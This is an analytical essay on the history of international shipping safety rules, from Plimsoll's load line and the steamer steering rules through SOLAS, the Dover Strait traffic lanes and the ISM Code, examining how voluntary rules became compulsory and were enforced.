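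Cost is an obvious difference. In October 2026 sustainable methanol cost $48.47 per gigajoule in Singapore, compared with $22.78 for conventional fuel, so an owner who switched alone would be at a serious disadvantage. The large markets also disagreed, with the European Union and China in favour and the United States against. Drezner would expect deadlock in that situation, but so would anyone who thinks states avoid expensive commitments, and this case doesn't show which explanation is right. It does show that a large market can give a state more influence than votes or a large fleet can. The United States registers only a small share of the world's merchant tonnage, and its threats concerned access to its ports and markets.

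Germany's shipowners supported the framework, even though they would have to pay under it, because the European Union and Britain already have similar rules, which put European owners at a disadvantage (cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt* (2026)). A global obligation would impose the same costs on their competitors. Without one, an owner may pay extra for clean fuel to meet one port's rules and get no credit for it at the next.

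## Load lines, steering rules and the Titanic: shipping before 1945

A private body proposed a limit on how deeply owners could load their ships as early as 1835. In 1873 a royal commission was considering a legal limit, and British shipowners worried about foreign competitors much as German owners do today. One experienced owner thought a legal limit would force British firms to sell their ships or move them to a foreign flag. Parliament fixed a limit anyway in 1890, and governments agreed on an international one in 1930.

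### The three-inch rule

*Freeboard* is the height of a ship's deck above the waterline. A heavily loaded ship has little of it, so waves wash over the deck more easily and the ship has less buoyancy to spare if it floods. In 1835 Lloyd's Register, the London classification society, asked owners to leave three inches of freeboard for every foot of depth in the hold, so a ship with a 20-foot hold would have five feet.

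Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The Plimsoll line* says that owners used this voluntary rule extensively until 1880, but the Foundation has also written that many ignored it. Both could be true. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Samuel Plimsoll and ship safety* notes that the rule covered only ships that Lloyd's Register classed, so an owner could avoid it by leaving a ship unclassed.

Overloading was very profitable. A steamer 250 feet long and 35 feet wide can carry roughly 17 more tons for every inch deeper it sits in the water, or about 200 tons for a foot. An owner with full insurance lost little if the ship sank, so the crew bore most of the danger, much as a chemical firm's leaks mostly harm its neighbour.

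Insurers had a reason to make overloading expensive, and some tried. The London Salvage Association, which looked after underwriters' interests, used the three-inch rule and warned owners whose ships exceeded it. Lifeboat magazine's *The Unseaworthy Ships' Commission*, a summary of the royal commission's first report, says such warnings usually worked. New York's underwriters went further with grain, which can shift in the hold and capsize a ship. From 1860 they insured a grain cargo only if it was stowed under their rules.

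But witnesses told the commission that owners were sending hundreds of old, unseaworthy wooden ships to sea after withdrawing them from Lloyd's Register. Other owners reportedly looked for the classification society with the easiest terms. Lloyd's Register couldn't keep a dangerous ship in port by refusing to class it.

### Plimsoll's campaign

Samuel Plimsoll, a coal merchant and Member of Parliament, took up the load line after hearing James Hall, a Newcastle merchant, speak against overloading in 1870. His book *Our Seamen* (1873) blamed rotten ships, corrupt owners and overloading for deaths at sea, and it caused a public outcry. Plimsoll was careless with facts, both in the book and in his evidence to the commission. He said that the Board of Trade, the department responsible for shipping, had held only three inquiries into lost ships in 1869, when it had held 37.

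The commission had much better credentials. Its members included two dukes, an admiral and several MPs, and it heard from shipowners, surveyors and insurers. In 1873 it rejected a legal limit based on the depth of the hold, and its final report in 1874 recommended no load line. That June, Plimsoll's bill for a compulsory line failed by three votes. When the government dropped its shipping bill in July 1875, Plimsoll shook his fist at the prime minister, Benjamin Disraeli, in the House of Commons. The public took his side, and within weeks Parliament passed a temporary law, which it made permanent in 1876.

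If Parliament had followed the more credible adviser, it would not have required a load line. But the commission's objections to the three-inch rule were reasonable. The rule ignored a ship's shape and strength, and some witnesses expected owners to respond by building lighter, weaker ships.

The 1876 Act left the technical problem to owners. They had to mark each ship with a circle crossed by a horizontal line, but they could put the mark wherever they liked, so they could comply without carrying less cargo. *Plimsoll draws the line* (Boult, 2026) repeats a story that one master put it on his ship's funnel, but gives no source. Thomas Farrer, the senior official at the Board of Trade, told a parliamentary committee in 1880 that he had never liked the owners' line and would abolish it.

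### Where to put the line

Benjamin Martell, the chief surveyor of Lloyd's Register, had begun work on a better method in 1873. His tables used *reserve buoyancy*, the watertight volume of a ship above the waterline. A ship with a strong enclosed structure on deck can have much more reserve buoyancy than a ship without one, even if their holds are the same depth, so it may be safe with less freeboard. Martell had his surveyors record how deep ships sat in various ports, and by 1882 he had tables for every type of vessel.

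In late 1883 the government appointed a committee of experts under Edward Reed, a former chief constructor of the navy. In August 1885 it agreed unanimously on a set of tables. Lloyd's Register Foundation says that the load line rests largely on Martell's work. The foundation has an interest in saying so, but the government did rely heavily on Lloyd's Register. In its *Instructions to Surveyors*, the Board of Trade accepted the committee's tables and promised not to detain cargo ships that stayed within them. It also accepted a Lloyd's Register certificate as proof that the line was in the right place.

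Ships without an official freeboard were to "receive the particular notice of the staff". An owner could still refuse to have one assigned, but risked a delay in port. That risk gave the freeboard tables some force for several years before the 1890 Act required British ships to carry a line based on them. In 1906 Parliament extended the requirement to foreign ships in British ports, which met part of the owners' complaint about competition.

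Lloyd's Register supplied a rough method, then a good one, and surveyors who could apply it, but the threat of detention had to come from the state.

Plimsoll's share of the credit is disputed. Glover (2020), in *Samuel Plimsoll and the 1880 Carriage of Grain Legislation*, argues that others did the hard work of finding a usable line. Glover is not neutral, since his great-grandfather's brother, the shipowner John Glover, published a rebuttal of *Our Seamen*. But the dates support his argument, because in 1878, twelve years before the law fixed the line, Plimsoll told his constituents that his special work was done. Plimsoll did draw attention to the problem, and Glover concedes that nobody can know when Parliament would have dealt with it without him.

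### Which way to turn

Captains have a better reason to follow steering rules than owners have to limit their cargo, because a collision endangers both ships. If the theory of coordination is right, a visible rule should spread with little enforcement. Several bodies proposed rules for steamships in the nineteenth century:

| Year | Issuing body | Main rule for two steamers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
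| 1831 | House of Commons committee | If suddenly close and head-on, both turn left | Nobody put it into force |
| 1840 | Trinity House | If in danger of colliding, both turn right | The steam trade generally adopted it, and Parliament later made it law |
| 1863 | British government, with France | Head-on, both turn right; when crossing, the ship with the other on its right gives way | More than 30 states accepted it by the end of 1864 |
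| 1889 | Washington conference | As in 1863, but the ship with right of way must also keep its speed | Britain put it into force in 1897 |

The 1831 committee's suggestions had "never been adopted", according to a later official report quoted in Irish Waterways History's *The rules of the road* (2019). The 1840 rules from Trinity House, the corporation that looked after England's lighthouses, were much more widely adopted. In February 1841 Henry Labouchere, the minister responsible for trade, told the Commons that the Admiralty and most of the steam trade had adopted them. According to Hansard, he saw no need for a law and thought general consent would work better than legislation for foreign steamers.

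Sailors may have respected Trinity House more than a committee of politicians, but its rules had other advantages. Kemp, in *Factors in the Prevention of Collisions at Sea*, explains that Trinity House presented them as practices that sailors already accepted. The Royal Navy had issued a similar rule for steamers in 1839. Trinity House could also enforce the rules on its own vessels. Courts treated them as evidence of what a competent sailor would do, so a captain who ignored them might lose a lawsuit. Trinity House's standing probably influenced the courts, but the other advantages would have helped a less respected body too.

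The threat of a lawsuit mattered because not everyone had to pay for collision damage. Sailing ships already had a customary rule about which should give way, but in 1808 a writer on seamanship complained that accidents still happened because of the "occasional imperiousness of men of war who pay not for damage". A naval captain who expected other ships to move, and would not have to pay for a collision, had less reason to follow the custom.

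Despite Labouchere's confidence, Parliament made Trinity House's steamer rules law in 1846, and in 1851, possibly by mistake, it required sailing ships to turn right too. The rule was bad. In one of Kemp's examples, two ships travelling at 10 and 15 knots will collide in 30 minutes if they hold their courses, but in 15 minutes if both obey the rule and turn right.

The rule could also cause a collision between ships that were going to miss each other. In 1860 a Captain Drew described this to a parliamentary committee. Two ships are about to pass safely, each with the other on its right. One captain thinks they are too close and turns right, into the other's path. The collision then seems to prove there was a danger, so the blame falls on the captain who held his course. Courts were severe with captains who hadn't turned, and many sailors took to turning right in every encounter so that they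 would at least be legally blameless.

Two captains could both follow the steering rule and still collide, unlike in the simplest coordination problem, where any rule works if everyone follows it. Widespread adoption showed that the rule was well known and that ignoring it was risky in court, but it was poor evidence that the rule prevented accidents.

### Thirty countries in two years

The Board of Trade drafted a replacement in December 1860 and sent it to France the following May. The French government added the rule for crossing steamers, which requires one ship to give way and the other to hold its course. The new rules took effect in June 1863.

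Joining was easy because the British Act only required a foreign government to say that it was willing for the rules to apply to its ships. Britain would then publish an order to that effect. All but five of the foreign states that joined had done so by the end of 1863, and the United States passed almost identical rules of its own in April 1864. The rules spread without a treaty or an inspectorate because a country that kept different rules would have endangered its own ships, and the two governments that had drafted the text controlled a great deal of shipping between them.

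The rules then became binding even without a treaty because states had generally adopted them. In April 1867 the British steamer Scotia collided with the American sailing ship Berkshire in mid-Atlantic, and the Berkshire sank. The rules required sailing ships to carry red and green side lights and no white light. The Berkshire had only a white light near its deck, which the Scotia's officer took for the masthead light of a distant steamer. In *The Scotia*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the Berkshire's owners. It accepted that neither country could legislate for the other's ships on the open ocean, but held that the consent of more than thirty states had made the rules the law of the sea.

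Compliance lagged behind adoption. The Berkshire's lawyer told the court that many sailing ships still didn't show coloured lights away from the coast. The claim helped his client, but it is plausible, because somebody has to tend the lamps every night, and on most nights in mid-ocean no other ship is near enough to see them. Turning the agreed way takes a captain almost no effort, so coordination theory explains the steering rules better than it explains the lights.

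Publicity also helped captains to learn the rules. Thomas Gray, a Board of Trade official who later signed the load-line instructions, turned the rules into four short verses. Printers produced about 250,000 copies, and the verses also appeared in French, German and Italian. Critics complained that Gray had no experience as a sailor, but this doesn't seem to have reduced sales.

### The Washington conference

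Rules became harder to change once most countries shared them. In 1869 a speaker in the Commons said that two of the steamship rules had caused collisions, but he thought it undesirable to change, without good cause, rules that almost every maritime nation had accepted.

Twenty years later the United States called an international conference in Washington. The conference recommended that a ship with right of way keep its speed as well as its course, so that the other captain could predict its position. It also proposed requiring ships to give sound signals when they changed course to avoid a collision. British shipowners' societies protested, and one predicted that the changes would cause more collisions than they prevented. In January 1895 opponents held a mass meeting in Liverpool, where speakers ridiculed the Board of Trade.

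The new rules took effect in July 1897, nearly eight years after the conference. The 1863 rules had gone from first draft to acceptance by more than thirty states in about four years. The Washington conference was more international and more formal than the earlier exchange of drafts between London and Paris, so the procedure that produces a text cannot be the main explanation for how fast it spreads. The 1863 rules replaced a rule that courts and captains already distrusted, whereas the Washington delegates were asking countries to change rules that worked tolerably well, for modest benefits.

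The conference also did not fully control its own text. The American delegation proposed that a ship with right of way should take action itself once the other ship could no longer avoid a collision alone, but every other delegation voted against this. Within months a British committee revived the proposal in almost the same words, and it entered the 1897 rules as a note. Sound signals were compulsory, but Kemp, a qualified ship's master, wrote in 1973 that sailors rarely gave them outside the examination room.

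### Lanes across the Atlantic

In 1855 Matthew Maury, an American naval officer, proposed separate lanes for eastbound and westbound steamers across the North Atlantic. A collision the year before had killed more than 300 people. International conferences and committees discussed shipping routes five times between 1866 and 1891, but each time left the choice to the steamship companies, according to an encyclopedia entry hosted by EPFL.

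Thirteen passenger lines signed an agreement in November 1898, 43 years after Maury's proposal. Wikipedia's *North Atlantic Track Agreement* says that it set out seven routes, with the two main ones 60 miles apart, and that following them was voluntary. Employers still expected their captains to keep to the lanes. The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Report* on the Titanic says that a White Star captain who left the agreed track had to explain himself at the end of the voyage. The company always approved if the reason was safety rather than a shorter passage.

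Competition probably contributed more to the delay than doubts about Maury's idea. A lane that avoided fog and ice could be longer, so a company that used it alone would have had slower crossings and still met its rivals' ships coming the other way. Once the main passenger lines had agreed, each gave up less by joining. A handful of firms carried much of the traffic, so they could also see whether the others kept to the agreement.

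### After the Titanic

The White Star liner Titanic was on one of the agreed routes when it struck an iceberg in April 1912. About 1,500 people died. The ship was carrying more than 2,200 people and had lifeboats for 1,178, which was more than British law required. The Board of Trade's lifeboat scale stopped rising at 10,000 tons, and the Titanic was over 46,000.

A US Senate committee reported in May, and Lord Mersey, the British Wreck Commissioner, reported in July. Both recommended lifeboats for everyone on board, more boat drills and a radio watch by day and night. Mersey also wanted ships to slow down or change course after dark when there was ice ahead, and called for an international conference.

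Some of the changes came too early for either report to have caused them. The Titanic's sister ship Olympic had extra collapsible lifeboats by 24 April, when it was due to leave Southampton. Its stokers refused to sail because they didn't trust these boats. White Star could see without official advice that passengers would now consider the number of lifeboats before buying a ticket. Passengers can't check a radio watch as easily, so legislation mattered more there. In July 1912, Congress required many passenger ships to keep one.

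Thirteen countries signed the first SOLAS convention in London in January 1914. It required lifeboats for everyone on board, a radio watch on larger passenger ships and stronger watertight subdivision. It also set up an ice patrol in the North Atlantic, which the United States would run and other countries would help to pay for. Steamship companies still chose the Atlantic routes. The convention was due to take effect in July 1915, but by then most of the major signatories were at war, and it never did.

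Many governments nevertheless put parts of the treaty into their own law. The ice patrol didn't need the treaty either, because American ships had begun watching for ice in 1912 and one willing country could protect everyone's ships. Kemp calls the disaster a highly effective impetus for safety measures, citing lifeboats and the ice patrol.

More lifeboats did not suit every ship. In July 1915 the excursion steamer Eastland, which had a history of instability, rolled over beside its dock in Chicago, and 844 people died. Its owners had added boats and rafts three weeks earlier, and their weight high on the ship may have contributed to the capsize.

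Eighteen countries agreed on a second SOLAS convention in 1929, and it took effect in 1933. It kept the main provisions of the 1914 convention, including lifeboats for all, the radio watch and the ice patrol. By then these were familiar practice on many passenger ships, so the large lines had to change much less to comply than they would have in 1911. The United States, whose Senate had been first to recommend several of these measures, ratified the convention only in 1936, after a fire on the liner Morro Castle killed more than 130 people.

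### The less famous proposals

Load lines, steering rules and lifeboats are well known because they succeeded, so the record of a single committee gives a better idea of how often safety recommendations succeed. In 1836 James Silk Buckingham, an MP and former sea captain, persuaded the Commons to set up a committee to investigate losses at sea. The committee blamed badly designed ships, the tonnage laws, excessive insurance and incompetent officers, among other causes.

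The next year, Buckingham introduced a bill to make ships' officers sit examinations. The minister responsible called this "an unjust interference with the rights of the shipping interest", and the Commons rejected the bill. From 1850, officers had to hold certificates, but Parliament did not legislate on excessive insurance until 1906. Glover notes that ship design was still causing concern in 1880 and that a royal commission took up the tonnage laws in 1881. Judging the committee only by certificates would therefore overstate its success.

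Some recommendations became law and then failed. A committee of 1839 persuaded Parliament to stop timber ships from British North America carrying cargo on deck in winter. Owners evaded the law by building large enclosed structures on deck and filling them with timber, or by obtaining their clearance papers in American ports. Officials could not enforce the law, and Parliament repealed it in 1862. Shipowners agreed that winter deck cargoes were dangerous, but they feared that a ban would only help their foreign rivals.

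The successful rules were usually in use before they became compulsory. In 1880 a parliamentary committee on grain cargoes recommended making compulsory what most shipowners were already doing. Trinity House had written down what it took to be existing practice, and the load-line tables drew on records of how deeply ships were actually loaded. Such rules mainly affected the minority of owners and captains who had held out, so they had little "depth", as Downs and colleagues use the term.

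The issuing body also depended on others to put pressure on those who refused to comply. Lloyd's Register needed the Board of Trade's power to detain ships, and Trinity House needed the courts. After the Titanic sank, passengers' attention to safety added to the pressure. Without the 1890 Act, the three-inch rule of 1835 might now be as little known as the Commons committee's advice to turn left.

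## Traffic lanes in the Dover Strait, 1961 to 1999

Ships in the Dover Strait were advised to use traffic lanes for years before the law required it. Researchers counted collisions and ships going the wrong way there, which makes it possible to examine what the legal requirement added.

The strait is about 18 miles wide at its narrowest, with sandbanks in the middle. Around 1970, several hundred ships a day passed through it. Nearly 80 percent of them were sailing neither to nor from a British port, so Britain could not expect to control them with its own laws.

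### How the lanes began

The French hydrographic office, which publishes official guidance for navigators, recommended in 1957 that ships on the route from the strait to Ushant keep to the right. Oudet, a retired French naval officer, wrote in *Maritime Traffic and Hydrography* that such an office could not expect conclusive results on its own. A captain who followed the advice had little reason to think an oncoming ship would do the same. Oudet thought navigators first had to agree among themselves.

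In 1961 the British, French and German institutes of navigation set up a working group to seek that agreement. Its plan came from a Captain Lynes, who commanded a cross-Channel ferry. Ships heading north-east would use a lane on the French side and ships heading south-west a lane on the English side, so that all ships kept to the right. The group published its report in October 1962.

The IMO, then called IMCO, did not accept the plan immediately. According to *Traffic Regulation at Sea* (1963), the IMCO safety committee broadly agreed in January 1963 but wanted governments to study the report and captains to give their opinion. The working group sent a questionnaire to some 10,000 ships through the International Chamber of Shipping, a shipowners' association. About a quarter replied, and 92 percent of those favoured the lanes. The poll also told thousands of captains about the plan well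 before it started.

The safety committee accepted the plan in April 1964. In September 1965 the full Assembly passed a resolution, IMCO's *Navigation in the Strait of Dover* (1965), recommending that governments advise their ships to follow the lanes once better buoys and lights were in place. The lanes opened in June 1967, and following them was voluntary.

### What the institutes contributed

The 1965 resolution names the three institutes and their conclusions, so there is evidence of their part in the scheme besides their own accounts. In *Traffic Separation in the Dover Strait*, Richey (1971), the British institute's secretary, attributed the institutes' influence to the "unofficial character" of their working groups. Members could discuss a problem freely instead of defending prepared positions, and the IMO paid attention to the results.

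These groups were fairly close to government, however. When the British institute convened a committee on the strait in February 1971, the Royal Navy's hydrographer chaired it. Its members included an official from the Department of Trade and Industry, a US Coast Guard officer, a pilot, a ferry captain, and representatives of Lloyd's and of British, French, German, Dutch and Scandinavian shipowners. By the time such a committee's advice reached a government, many of the people who would have to approve or follow it had already argued about it. This might explain the institutes' success better than prestige does.

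Oudet adds that the hydrographic offices took part in the early work but deliberately stayed in the background, because the decision belonged to navigators and the offices did not want to pressure them. In this case, official bodies thought it better for a private group to issue the recommendation.

Some shipowners needed little persuasion to adopt separate routes. The major tanker companies were already using them in the strait before June 1967, and in 1964 a group of owners had set up lanes for its own ships in places such as Gibraltar.

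### The rival plan

In August 1969 two eminent British bodies asked the government to support swapping the lanes. One was Trinity House, whose steering rules Parliament had made law in 1846. The other was the Honourable Company of Master Mariners, a professional body for merchant captains. Members of both had sat on the original routing committee, and both bodies had accepted its plan in principle.

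They explained their change of mind in *The Case for Revision of Routing* (Trinity House and the Honourable Company of Master Mariners, 1970). After the IMO accepted the lanes, the largest tankers grew from about 50,000 tons to over 200,000, and they needed more than 60 feet of water instead of 40. A loaded tanker heading north-east had to give way to ferries coming from France on its right. It did so by turning right, towards the shoals. If the lanes were swapped, it would turn into deeper water.

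The two bodies also sent out about 1,200 questionnaires and received 462 replies, 70 percent of which favoured the swap. A separate poll by an association of merchant officers found two-thirds in favour. In November 1970 an MP read the Commons a letter from a Trinity House pilot who supported the plan (Hansard, 1970).

The Board of Trade declined to back the proposal that ships keep left in the strait, and an expert group at the IMO found it unacceptable. The main objection was that ships kept right everywhere else. Oudet pointed out in *Reversal of the Traffic Flow in the Dover Strait* that the two streams would therefore have to cross at each end. Trinity House replied that many ships already crossed there to pick up pilots or reach deep water.

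The plan's sponsors had told captains that most collisions happened around the Sandettie bank, but the institute's editors found that only 7 of the 37 collisions on the sponsors' own map were there. The editors also objected that the questionnaire had described the merits of only one scheme.

Richey's committee also noted that some masters still seemed confused after three and a half years of lanes, and that a swap would make this worse. It wanted a much stronger case for a radical change than for keeping the existing system. The existing lanes were already a focal point, so a slightly better arrangement might not have been worth the switch.

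The episode is weak evidence about which set of sponsors had more standing, because the institutes' lanes were already on the charts. But Oudet says the working group had rejected almost the same layout eight years earlier, when there were no lanes to protect. He also suspected that the plan would favour English ports, perhaps unintentionally. Whether or not he was right, a proposal from two British bodies was more open to that suspicion than one from institutes in three countries.

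### The wrecks of 1971 and the move to obligation

On 11 January 1971 the Peruvian freighter Paracas hit the tanker Texaco Caribbean in fog off Dover. The tanker exploded and eight of its crew died. HM Coastguard's *The three channel disasters that gave rise to modern Vessel Traffic Services* says that the Paracas had ignored the recommended route to shorten its passage. The next day the German ship Brandenburg struck the wreck and sank, and on 27 February the Greek ship Niki did the same. About 50 people died in the three collisions.

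Richey's committee met on 3 February, between the second and third sinkings. It discussed making the lanes compulsory but thought that the difficulties of enforcement would "probably prove insuperable". The British government disagreed, and in March it proposed to the IMO's safety committee that every state should require its ships to travel in the prescribed direction. Hansard (1971) records that the safety committee accepted the proposal unanimously and extended it to all the lanes the IMO had adopted worldwide.

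So the government, rather than the body that had done most to create the lanes, asked for them to be made compulsory, after three wrecks in seven weeks. The institutes' earlier work still mattered because governments and their shipowners already knew the scheme, so governments could agree within weeks to enforce it.

Making the scheme binding took much longer. The committee drafted an amendment to SOLAS, but like some others under the old procedure of formal acceptance, it never took effect. In the meantime the IMO recommended that governments make it an offence for their own ships to go the wrong way. A 1972 conference then put Rule 10, on traffic lanes, into the international collision regulations.

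| Date | What changed | Who had to obey |
|---|---|---|
| June 1967 | The lanes opened | Nobody |
| 1971 | The IMO asked governments to make wrong-way sailing an offence | Nobody, until a government acted |
| 1 September 1972 | British law changed | British ships |
| By December 1975 | Some other countries had acted | British and certain foreign ships |
| July 1977 | The 1972 collision regulations took effect | Ships of most flags |

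This is why sources give different dates for the obligation. A minister told the Lords in September 1972 that the scheme was now mandatory for British ships, while the Coastguard dates the mandatory scheme to 1977. *The Effectiveness of Ship Routing off North West Europe* (Cockcroft, 1983) reflects both dates, stating that compliance had been compulsory for all ships for five years and for some for as many as ten. A Franco-British paper to the IMO says that the scheme was "established" in 1977, although it had begun as a voluntary scheme ten years earlier.

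### Collisions under the voluntary lanes

Whether the voluntary lanes reduced collisions depends on which years one compares. The institute's editors and Trinity House produced these figures:

| Measure | Before the lanes | After |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions a year (seven years before, 39 months after) | 12.3 | 9.8 |
| Collisions in 39 months | 28 | 32 |
| Collisions in 37 months, Trinity House's wider area | 30 | 37 |
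| Collisions per foggy day (four years before, three after) | 0.38 | 0.30 |

The annual count of collisions had been as high as 19 in 1963–64, but it was only 3 in the last year before the lanes opened, when there was unusually little fog. The lanes therefore look harmful if compared with that year alone, but useful if compared with a longer period. Most collisions happened in fog, so allowing for it favours the lanes. However, A. N. Black, who examined the figures for the institute's journal, noted that collisions per foggy day might already have been falling before 1967.

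None of these differences is large enough to settle the question. The editors calculated that Trinity House's second count would have had to be below 14 or above 46 to be statistically significant, so even a 40 percent fall in collisions could have gone undetected. Richey's committee compared 44 months on each side of the change, found the collision rate about constant, and drew no conclusion.

Most captains followed the advice, though they faced no penalty for ignoring it. A survey by the British, French and Belgian authorities found that about 5 percent of ships were not observing the lanes, while earlier surveys had suggested a figure in the teens. The focal point theory would predict such high compliance even without a penalty.

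But a captain could still expect to meet ships going the wrong way. If 300 ships a day used the strait and 5 percent went the wrong way, each lane would have seven or eight wrong-way ships a day. A ship that spent three hours in a lane would meet about six hours' worth of them, or roughly two. Munday, a tanker captain, reported in *Dover Strait Routing* meeting a ship going against the recommended direction on nearly every transit, though some of these ships may have strayed out of the coastal zone.

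Those few ships probably caused a large share of the collisions. Richey's committee found that 70 percent of collisions since 1967 had happened inside the one-way lanes, and that about 60 percent of these, or 42 percent of all collisions, seemed to involve ships meeting head-on. In most of these head-on collisions, one ship was probably in the wrong lane. The committee worked out the ships' directions from their ports of departure and destination, so the head-on figure is rough, but it explains why governments worried about the last 5 percent.

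### Law, radar and traffic

Contraventions of the scheme fell from 22 a day in 1972 to 6 in 1977, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard about an Anglo-French survey. Lighter traffic cannot explain the fall, because about 300 ships a day passed through the strait in both years. The share breaking the rules fell from about 7 percent to 2 percent. The 1977 survey lasted only three days, but luck is an unlikely explanation, because at the 1972 rate it would have recorded about 66 contraventions instead of 18.

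The survey took place in June 1977, before the new collision regulations took effect on 15 July. Most of the measured improvement came before the rule covered ships of most flags. Some captains may have changed their habits early because they knew the rule was coming. National laws could also have contributed, since they already required British ships and some foreign ones to follow the lanes.

Radar surveillance grew over the same years. According to a coastguard timeline on the Nippon Foundation's website, limited British radar coverage began in 1971, a round-the-clock information service in 1972, French radar in 1973 and longer-range British radar in 1976. Patrol craft identified offenders, and Britain reported foreign ships to their flag states. *The Dover Strait Traffic Separation Scheme and the Collision Regulations* (Irving, 1983) describes half-hourly broadcasts that warned other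 ships about "rogues" in the lanes. The master of a British ship could be fined up to £50,000.

A comparison with other parts of the Channel suggests that surveillance improved compliance in the Dover Strait. In the 1977 survey, a considerably higher percentage of ships broke the rules off the Casquets, Ushant and the Lizard than in the Strait. The IMO had adopted lanes in those places too, so its standing could not explain the difference, and the authorities responded by planning more surveillance there. Geography may also have contributed, because lanes around a headland can be far from shore, where ships of the time had more difficulty fixing their position, and a captain may have more to gain by cutting the corner.

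The effects of surveillance and law are hard to separate completely because each made the other more useful. Radar can detect a wrong-way ship, but a fine requires a law and a court willing to apply it. In 1971 an MP asked what Liberia would do about offenders under its flag, and the minister could only answer that each state had to pass its own legislation. The record does suggest that compliance improved a great deal while the law still varied from state to state.

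Collisions also fell. In *The Dover Strait Traffic Separation Scheme*, Cockcroft (2004) counted 60 in the strait from 1956 to 1960 and 16 from 1976 to 1980, a fall of 73 percent. He was correcting an article that had spread those 16 collisions over twenty years, which understated the annual rate by a factor of four and so exaggerated the lanes' success. There were apparently 13 collisions from 1999 to 2001, a somewhat higher annual rate than in the late 1970s.

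Better compliance can explain only part of the fall in collisions. The institute counted about ten a year in the early years of the lanes, of which about four were between ships meeting head-on inside the lanes. Preventing all four would have left six a year, but Cockcroft's later count averages about three. The two counts used different criteria, which may account for some of the gap. Hazard broadcasts to ships may also have helped, and more ships carried radar. Part of the long-term fall that Cockcroft found also came before 1967.

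The types of collision that remained are better evidence that separating traffic worked. *Ships' Routeing* (Paton, 1983) reproduces Cockcroft's maps of collisions in the Channel between ships on opposite courses. Such collisions became much rarer after the lanes opened, and the remaining ones tended to happen in the gaps between one set of lanes and the next. A general improvement in seamanship or equipment would not obviously produce that pattern.

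Rule 10 required ships to cross the lanes as nearly as practicable at right angles, and strict enforcement had a drawback. Irving reports complaints that crossing ships now held their course for too long before giving way, apparently because their captains worried about how a turn would look on the shore radar. Captains in the 1850s had also acted to avoid blame, by turning right.

### Voluntary position reports

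In January 1979 Britain and France began asking some ships to report their position and cargo by radio as they passed through the strait. The British government estimated that about 60 percent of the loaded tankers and gas and chemical carriers invited to report did so in the first year, according to Hansard (1980). In IMO's *Mandatory Ship Reporting System for the Dover Strait* (1998), the two governments said that only 25 to 30 percent of ships reported, and asked for a compulsory system.

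The first figure covers large ships with dangerous cargoes and the second appears to cover all ships above 300 gross tons, so compliance may not have halved. Both are far below the 95 percent of ships that had followed the voluntary lanes in the same strait.

The IMO had adopted the lanes, while the reporting scheme was an Anglo-French arrangement, but the two measures differed more in the incentives they gave captains. Using the correct lane keeps a captain clear of oncoming ships, whereas reporting by radio gives useful information to the coastguard and other ships but benefits the captain less, and does not reduce the risk of a head-on collision for the ship that calls. Reporting could even be against the captain's interests, because the two governments wanted it partly to identify ships that broke Rule 10 or polluted the sea. Reporting became compulsory in 1999 for every ship above 300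 gross tons.

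## The safety management code for ships, 1982 to 1998

In July 1998, the SOLAS convention made the International Safety Management (ISM) Code binding and so began to regulate how shipping companies manage safety from their offices. Governments had refused some of the code's main requirements ten years earlier, and the IMO's archives record how they came to accept them.

### What the code asks of a company

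Earlier SOLAS rules mostly covered a ship's structure and equipment. The ISM Code instead requires a company to have a safety management system. This includes a written policy, procedures for important tasks, plans for emergencies and a way for crews to report accidents and hazards. The company must also name a "designated person" ashore, who monitors safety and can go directly to top managers.

The company audits its own system, and the flag state or a classification society then certifies both the company and each ship. Port inspectors can detain a ship whose system is clearly failing.

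The code sets goals and leaves the company to write the procedures. A ferry company, for example, has to decide who closes the bow doors, who checks them and how the captain learns that they are shut. An auditor looks for evidence that the crew follows the procedure. If a captain reports that the procedure is unsafe and nobody responds, the designated person can raise it with the directors.

### The Herald of Free Enterprise

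On 6 March 1987 the British ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge, in Belgium, with its bow doors open. It capsized within minutes, and 193 people died. Captains had asked the company for lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, but managers had dismissed the idea. Lord Justice Sheen, who led the British inquiry, described the management's failures as "the disease of sloppiness", according to IMO's *Safety management and safety culture*.

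*Historical Insights into Designing International Maritime Safety Management Regulation* (Sharma, 2025) traces the international response through IMO records from 1987 to 1994. Britain began with equipment, drafting changes to SOLAS by July 1987. It later offered to pay for extra IMO meetings so that governments could adopt the changes sooner. The IMO adopted rules on door monitors and emergency lighting in April 1988, 13 months after the disaster.

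Britain's ideas about management made much slower progress. In December 1987 Britain proposed a new SOLAS chapter that would require companies to name a person ashore responsible for monitoring safety, and ships to carry operating manuals. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to extend the proposal from ferries to all ships, while the Netherlands thought the industry should write the guidelines for the manuals. INTERTANKO, an association of independent tanker owners, doubted that new rules were needed.

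In October 1988 an IMO working group rejected the proposal for a named person, although Sweden supported it. The group's members thought shipping companies were too varied for one arrangement to suit them all. The safety committee then decided it was too early to adopt the British chapter.

The IMO issued voluntary guidelines on safety management in October 1989. They did not mention a named person, despite objections from Britain, Canada and an international trade union confederation. By then Britain had written the named person and the manual into its own law.

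Much of this was familiar to shipowners. In 1982 the International Chamber of Shipping and an employers' body, the International Shipping Federation, had sent the IMO their own code of good management practice. Sweden suggested that the drafters of the IMO guidelines take this code into account, and an oil companies' association recommended using the code's format. Sharma's records begin in 1987, so they don't show how many owners followed the code in its first five years.

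### The Scandinavian Star

In April 1990 a fire on the Scandinavian Star, a ferry sailing from Norway to Denmark, killed 159 people. Many of the crew were new to the ship and had not practised for a fire. The following month Norway told the IMO that its own review had already shown a need to make the 1989 guidelines compulsory.

Norway's official inquiry agreed, and also called for flag states to verify that companies complied. Its recommendations reached the safety committee at its May 1991 meeting. There, the Nordic countries proposed a SOLAS chapter on safety management, and Britain again asked for a named person and a manual.

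| British proposal | Result by 1989 | Result after the fire |
|---|---|---|
| A named person ashore | Left out of the guidelines | Included in the revised guidelines of 1991 and the code of 1993 |
| An operating manual | Only general wording about clear instructions | Operating documents, with a list of subjects, in 1991 |
| A SOLAS chapter on management | "Premature" | Adopted in May 1994 |

The first two changes came quickly, but governments took longer to agree to make the code mandatory. In December 1992 the safety committee decided to keep the code voluntary at first, aiming to make it mandatory in stages. The IMO adopted the ISM Code as a voluntary code in November 1993.

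A small group chaired by Denmark then finished the SOLAS chapter by correspondence. Denmark sent it to a treaty conference in May 1994 without returning it to the safety committee, and the conference adopted it. Under tacit acceptance, the code became binding for passenger ships, tankers and bulk carriers on 1 July 1998, and for most other cargo ships four years later.

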